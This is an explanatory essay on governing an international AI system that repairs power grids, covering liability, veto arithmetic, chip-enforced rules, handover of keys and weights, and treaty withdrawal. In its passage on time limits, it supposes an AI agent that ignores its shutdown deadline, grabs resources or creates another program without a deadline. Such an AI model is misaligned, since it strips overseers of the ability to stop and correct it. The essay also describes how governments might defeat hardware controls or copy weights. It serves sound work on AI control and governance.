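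Immunity would stop a government from using its own courts to punish the agency for an inspection it disliked, or to seize the agency's computers. But it would also leave a patient in Peru with nowhere to seek redress if a faulty repair plan cut off power to a hospital. The agency would then fail the test of accountability, at least towards the people it had harmed.

A proof could make compensation even harder to win. The grid system's specification allows a major outage with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000 a year, so an outage would not show that anyone had broken the rules. A victim who had to prove negligence might well lose. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects avoids this problem by requiring a state that launches a satellite to pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. If an international organization owns the satellite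 and does not pay within six months, the victim's government can claim from the organization's members.

The 40 countries could adopt the same rule. Each would then have a financial reason to supervise the agency, although a poor country might hesitate to join if it could become liable for a blackout on another continent. To limit that risk, the members could cap each country's liability or buy insurance. They could also create the claims tribunal before switching on the system, so that victims wouldn't have to rely on a promise to create one later, as Haiti's victims did with the UN.

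### How quickly could states create one?

In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, UN members agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human decisions. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The talks in Geneva work by consensus, so a few countries that don't want to commit to rules can delay all the others.

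WAICO was set up much faster. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), and the founding states signed the agreement less than a year later. But China led the project, its main rival stayed out, and the members gave up very little. WAICO is evidence only that states can quickly create an AI organization that has little power over them.

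States have moved faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986. In September the IAEA's members adopted a convention requiring countries to report such accidents, and it took effect in October. It helped that the agency already existed and could host the negotiations, and that the new duty was narrow. A stabilization system is supposed to be working before a catastrophe, when governments would feel less pressure to agree.

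The removal of Syria's chemical weapons is a closer parallel because it required states to act together on dangerous material, not just share information. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. The Security Council endorsed it within two weeks, and by June 2014 the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. The OPCW supervised and verified the work. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals, and an American ship destroyed the most dangerous ones. Investigators later found that Syria's government had used sarin again in 2017, so it had either kept some or made more.

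## How could a veto, an expiry date and a handover be made to hold?

Members of a stabilization system could build their voting rules, time limits and succession plan into the keys and hardware the system needs to run. A government could still break these rules, but it would have to defeat the hardware as well as ignore a treaty. Nobody has tried this with a stabilization system, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, a proposal for controlling AI chips, Dalrymple's designs, the keys that protect the internet's address system, and North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

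### How many votes make a veto?

Suppose the 40 grid countries share n = 100 votes in proportion to their electricity use, and a decision needs k = 67. If a country with v votes objects alone, the others have 100 − v. It blocks the decision only if that number is below 67, which means:

v > n − k = 33

A country with 34 votes therefore has a veto, while a country with 33 does not, because the other 67 votes are just enough. The ARIA-commissioned report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) loosely states the threshold as "at least *n-k*" votes, which is one too few, so a government that relied on it could bargain for 33 votes and still be outvoted.

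The same arithmetic limits how many countries can have a veto. Two can hold 34 votes each, but three would need 102. To give five countries a veto through votes alone, the members would have to raise the threshold to at least 81. At exactly 81, the five would hold 20 votes each and the other 35 countries would have none. A higher threshold would leave some votes for the others but would also let groups with fewer votes block decisions. The UN Charter avoids this problem by naming the five countries that can veto Security Council resolutions.

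Members can also limit when a veto applies. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that vetoes over military uses of AI research take effect only when a predefined danger appears, with a procedure for appeals. A grid country might be allowed to suspend repairs if monitors found data that the world model could not explain, but not because of a trade dispute. Someone would still have to judge whether the condition had been met. The paper's mathematical model doesn't help with this, since it assumes that a veto is always enforced.

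### What happens when nobody agrees?

The effect of a veto depends on what happens without a decision. Suppose permission to run the grid system lapses each month unless 67 votes renew it. A country with 34 votes can switch the system off by refusing, and could demand an unrelated favour for its support. Even if each renewal had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one interruption in a year would be about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). Attackers would also know in advance when each interruption could begin.

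If permission instead continues until 67 votes revoke it, the same country can keep the system running against everyone else's wishes. Suppose engineers find an error in the world model that gives each weekly plan a 2% chance of causing a major outage. A country under attack might still want the repairs to continue, particularly if the error didn't affect its own equipment. After ten weeks of deadlock, the chance of at least one outage would be about 18%, when the members had agreed to a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

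| Rule | Votes that can keep the system running | Votes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless 67 votes renew it | 67 | 34 |
| Lapses unless 51 votes renew it | 51 | 50 |
| Continues unless 67 votes revoke it | 34 | 67 |

Under the middle rule, a country with 34 votes cannot by itself stop the system or keep it running. The members could use this rule for renewals and still require 67 votes to change the specification. The disadvantage is that a bare majority could keep the system running with nearly half the votes against it.

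### Putting the rules into chips

Aarne and Petrie propose a similar split between changing rules and extending them for the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip. A FlexHEG can prove what the chip has been doing, or stop the chip from running computations that break agreed rules. They did not design the proposal for a stabilization system, but its appendix on changing the rules deals with many of the same problems.

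In the basic version, every member of a small group of "approvers" must sign each change. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and the processor would contain their public keys from assembly. Requiring everyone's signature makes it hard to use the rules against one member. But any approver can refuse a new restriction, so new restrictions can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept. Adding approvers makes abuse harder and agreement slower. Smaller states could act together as one approver, though they would first have to agree among themselves.

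A supermajority could decide instead, with different numbers of votes for different states and perhaps some for large companies. But the majority might pass a rule that slowed down the type of chip one rival mainly used. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes. A state might accept fewer votes if it worried more about another country becoming too powerful and couldn't predict which of them would be outvoted.

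Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without an update would then lock down. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly. Expiry dates keep everyone on the same rules. Without them, a government could put off updating until its rivals had installed stricter rules, and then be the only one able to do what those rules prohibited.

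The expiry date creates a new danger. A government that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and let everyone else's chips lock down. So Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules when they can't all agree on new ones.

Choosing how many approvers must sign is hard. If one signature is enough, an approver can publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. If there are three approvers and two must sign, any two can threaten the third by refusing to sign. Chips could report which version they are running, but a government could claim that any that didn't report had been lost in transit. Each approver's signing key could be kept in a device that numbers its signatures and won't issue two that conflict, but nobody has worked out the details.

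Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each approver stop the chips, on the grounds that developing advanced AI should require the continuing consent of everyone with a major stake in it. They think this would be more practical if it applied only to research chips and chips serving existing users kept working. The 40 grid countries could make the same distinction, so that a deadlock would stop the operator from developing new kinds of repair but not from using approved ones.

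### Limits on what later members can change

Instead of locking down, a chip whose rules had expired could also fall back on a permanent "baseline ruleset" that allows any sufficiently small computation. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. With a good baseline, the approvers might not need extensions, because a failed negotiation would do much less damage. But a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware, and major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

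The first set of rules could restrict all later ones. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can write a precise rule against favouring particular states, since even a neutral-looking technical limit may hurt one country most. A numerical restriction would be easier to write precisely. For example, the grid countries could decide at the start that no future vote may raise the permitted yearly chance of a major outage above 1 in 1,000. A checker could enforce that number, but it couldn't stop a later majority from defining "major outage" more narrowly.

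A "ratchet" lets the rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie describe one that can only make the rules more permissive. Optional updates would achieve this, because users would install only those that gave them more freedom. This protects users against new restrictions, but it also means that nobody can force them to install a security fix. Such a ratchet would best suit a world that had just suffered a serious AI accident, where governments might begin by banning most large computations and then allow them one type at a time. It would be dangerous for the grid system, because the members could never reverse a decision to relax the outage limit.

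### Would members keep to the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival powers would keep to an agreement on AI. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each of them. A power that secretly breaks the agreement starts a race that it may win, but the race may also end in a catastrophe for both. Neither has a reason to cheat as long as:

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Here W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance of a catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first to cheat would win if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of zero.

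If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 74%. If W is 2, that limit falls to 56%. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, the model probably understates how attractive cheating is, because most governments would rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%.

The appendix also gives the wrong threshold for p, the chance of catastrophe above which nobody would cheat, however good their chances of winning. It gives 1/W, where W is the size of the prize, but the inequality gives 1 − 1/W. The two are equal when W is 2, but the error matters for larger prizes. When W is 4, the appendix's threshold is 25% and the correct one is 75%.

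Fast detection can preserve the agreement when the powers think catastrophe is unlikely. With W at 1.5, the agreement would survive if both powers put the risk at 5%, provided q stayed below 70%. In Dalrymple's model, a risk estimate that low restarted the race, largely because a player racing against a safe rival won 95% of the time. Aarne and Petrie instead assume that the rival would notice and start racing too.

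Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported what they were doing instead of enforcing the rules, although its collapse could set off a very fast race. A country that caught a rival cheating could respond immediately, whereas if chips enforced the rules, a country that found a way around them would get a head start while its rivals were still locked in. The members of a stabilization system would therefore need a way to release honest governments from the rules after someone had cheated.

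### Can members trust the hardware?

A worldwide system for controlling AI chips could be used for repression. Aarne and Petrie want to limit enforcement to specialized AI chips and keep it out of personal devices. They suggest that governments restrict its use to genuine threats to international security and write protections against abuse into national laws or constitutions. If chips needed a licence to run, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to grant it. With five such states, a user would lose access only if all five refused. Approvers could also grant permanent permission for some uses, such as running a model already found to be safe.

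These protections depend on hardware that rival governments do not yet trust. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would be good enough, because their designers were mostly protecting against less powerful attackers. Governments would also worry about hidden weaknesses, and people have long speculated that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor and have the device lock down whenever the processors' outputs differed, but they would still need a casing that both trusted.

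International inspectors could examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they tested 1 in 1,000, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model, and the same inspection would have a 0.1% chance of catching it. The members of a stabilization system would need much stricter checks on the few machines that held the system's weights.

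### How long should permission last?

Dalrymple's designs also put an expiry date on the AI's own plans, with suggested limits ranging from a week to decades. Writing as davidad in 2022, Dalrymple suggested that the founding coalition weigh the harm of locking in one policy against the time researchers would need to find a more complete solution to AI alignment. Kolly and Segerie add a limit of about a minute for the narrow AI agents that carry out individual tasks. If the results were bad, people could delete the policy, correct the world model or the specification, and train a new policy.

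The time limit works through the rewards used to train the agent. Suppose a repair agent can earn at most one point a minute, or 10,080 points in a week. If it loses 20,000 points for failing to shut down by the end of the week, no amount of extra repair work can make up for running late. The deadline arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to stop people from pressing a button or trick them into pressing it, as it might with an off switch.

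This gives an agent an incentive to stop on time but doesn't force it to. Training might produce an agent that ignores the deadline in unfamiliar situations. An agent that stops on time might still grab resources during its week, or create another program with no deadline. A separate limit in the hardware would help. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or that someone can switch off remotely.

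A short limit helps only if someone uses each renewal to check the system. Suppose again that the world model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in any week. The proof would support 99.9% confidence for one week but only about 35% for 20 years. If the countries renewed the policy every week for 20 years without updating the model, their confidence for the whole period would still be about 35%.

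Frequent renewals also give members more chances to use a veto. If the countries voted every week and each vote had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one interruption in a year would be about 41%, compared with 11% for monthly votes. The countries could separate technical renewal from political renewal. Engineers would compare the model with new data and run the proof checker every week, and governments would vote once a year on whether to keep the system.

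### What takes over when the system stops?

A stop order is much less dangerous if a backup is ready. Dalrymple described one arrangement in the 2024 thesis. Before the main system takes any action, a verifier must confirm that a simpler backup controller could very likely still bring everything to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once. It can do so because the verifier confirmed at the previous step that the backup could very likely recover from the current situation.

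In the power-grid example, the verifier would check every instruction to disconnect a substation and block it if the backup could not safely restore power with that substation disconnected. The backup could then handle a grid with only half of its repairs in place. Some repairs, such as replacing the software in every control room in a region at once, would become impossible unless engineers could divide them into smaller steps.

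In a 2025 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for a backup that would stay safe in a wider range of situations than the main system, even if it did less of the job. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has fewer safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. There can be several levels of backup. For the grid, the first might finish the repairs already under way, the second might restore the old software, and the third might return control to the engineers in each country.

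With such a backup, a government could veto further repairs without causing a blackout. OpenAI's emergency halt, by contrast, just cuts off a model's output. A backup that only keeps the grid stable won't close any more security holes, though, so a long dispute would still help attackers. Each country would also need its own copy of the backup and enough trained staff to use it, in case the dispute was with the operator.

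### What a new operator must receive

Replacing the operator would take more than a vote. A new operator would need at least five things from the old one:

| What must pass on | Why the new operator needs it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | To sign repair plans that the grids' equipment will accept | The old operator keeps a working copy |
| Weights | To run the AI that writes the plans | Copies are easy to make and hard to find |
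| Hardware | To supply the computing power and enforce the rules | The host country refuses to release it |
| World model | To redo the proofs as the grids change | Nobody on the new staff understands it |
| Specification | To know which limits apply | Members disagree about which version is in force |

Keys are the easiest of these to take away, because the members can replace them. On the day of the handover, every power company could set its equipment to accept only the new operator's key. The former operator might still have the weights, but the grids would reject its plans. This would not work for a system that could disable foreign data centres, because it could act without its targets accepting its instructions.

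The new operator would also need to know that it had received the right system. Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, lists this as an open problem, since people who did not verify the system themselves need a good reason to believe the proof covers the one they received. The certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would show whether anyone had changed the files. Showing that the data centre was really running those files would require trusted hardware.

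### How the internet shares control of a key

The internet's domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, has a root key that lets computers check that the addresses are genuine. Since 2010, the nonprofit ICANN has kept copies in tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony to use the key and streams it online.

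Each site has seven volunteers from around the world, who hold the keys to boxes containing smart cards. At least three must take part to activate the device, so blocking a ceremony would take five refusals. Another seven people hold parts of a code for recovering the root key if both sites are lost. Recovery takes five of them, so it would fail if three lost their parts.

Each ceremony normally approves about three months of working keys, which the American company Verisign uses for everyday signing. If the ceremonies stopped, the approvals would run out and many users would be unable to reach websites. In April 2020, when the pandemic made travel difficult, volunteers sent in their keys and watched remotely while ICANN's staff approved nine months of working keys instead of three. ICANN could extend the time limit safely because it acted before the existing approvals ran out.

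The 40 grid countries could share a root key in the same way and use it every three months to approve the operator's working key. To replace the operator, they would approve another organization's key. They should allow time to replace the root key itself. ICANN first replaced its root key in October 2018, a year later than planned, because some of the computers that relied on it did not seem ready.

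ICANN's arrangement has two weaknesses as a model for a stabilization system. Both sites are in the United States and the smart cards stay in the buildings, so the volunteers could delay a determined American government but probably not stop it. Also, the root key is kept in a safe most of the time, whereas a stabilization system's weights would be in constant use. Sharing control of a key can limit who gives the system orders, but it doesn't stop the operator from copying the system.

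### When a member leaves with what it has gained

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a country to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

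By then North Korea had removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that the agency had kept under seal, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after the test. The treaty did not require North Korea to give up anything it had built or learned as a member, and the other members have never agreed whether its withdrawal was valid. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back from a buyer that leaves the treaty.

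A government that left the grid system could return its equipment but keep copies of everything it had seen. Suppose it knew of 600 unrepaired security holes in its neighbours' grids, and the operator could fix 50 a week. Fixing them all would take 12 weeks, so three months' notice of leaving would be just enough, but one day's would not. It would be safer to give members only proofs that the repairs were safe, and never show them one another's security holes.

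A member's departure would be more dangerous if it hosted part of the system. With FlexHEGs, the chips in its data centres would keep enforcing the last agreed rules until those rules expired, and would then lock down or fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie expect that a country able to make its own chips could replace them over time, but that the others would have a chance to react. They add that countries could divide up the supply chain so that none of them could make advanced chips alone. These chips could stop working, whereas the IAEA's seals in North Korea could only show that someone had opened a container. But if the departing government had already copied the weights, it could run them on any older chips that lacked the controls.
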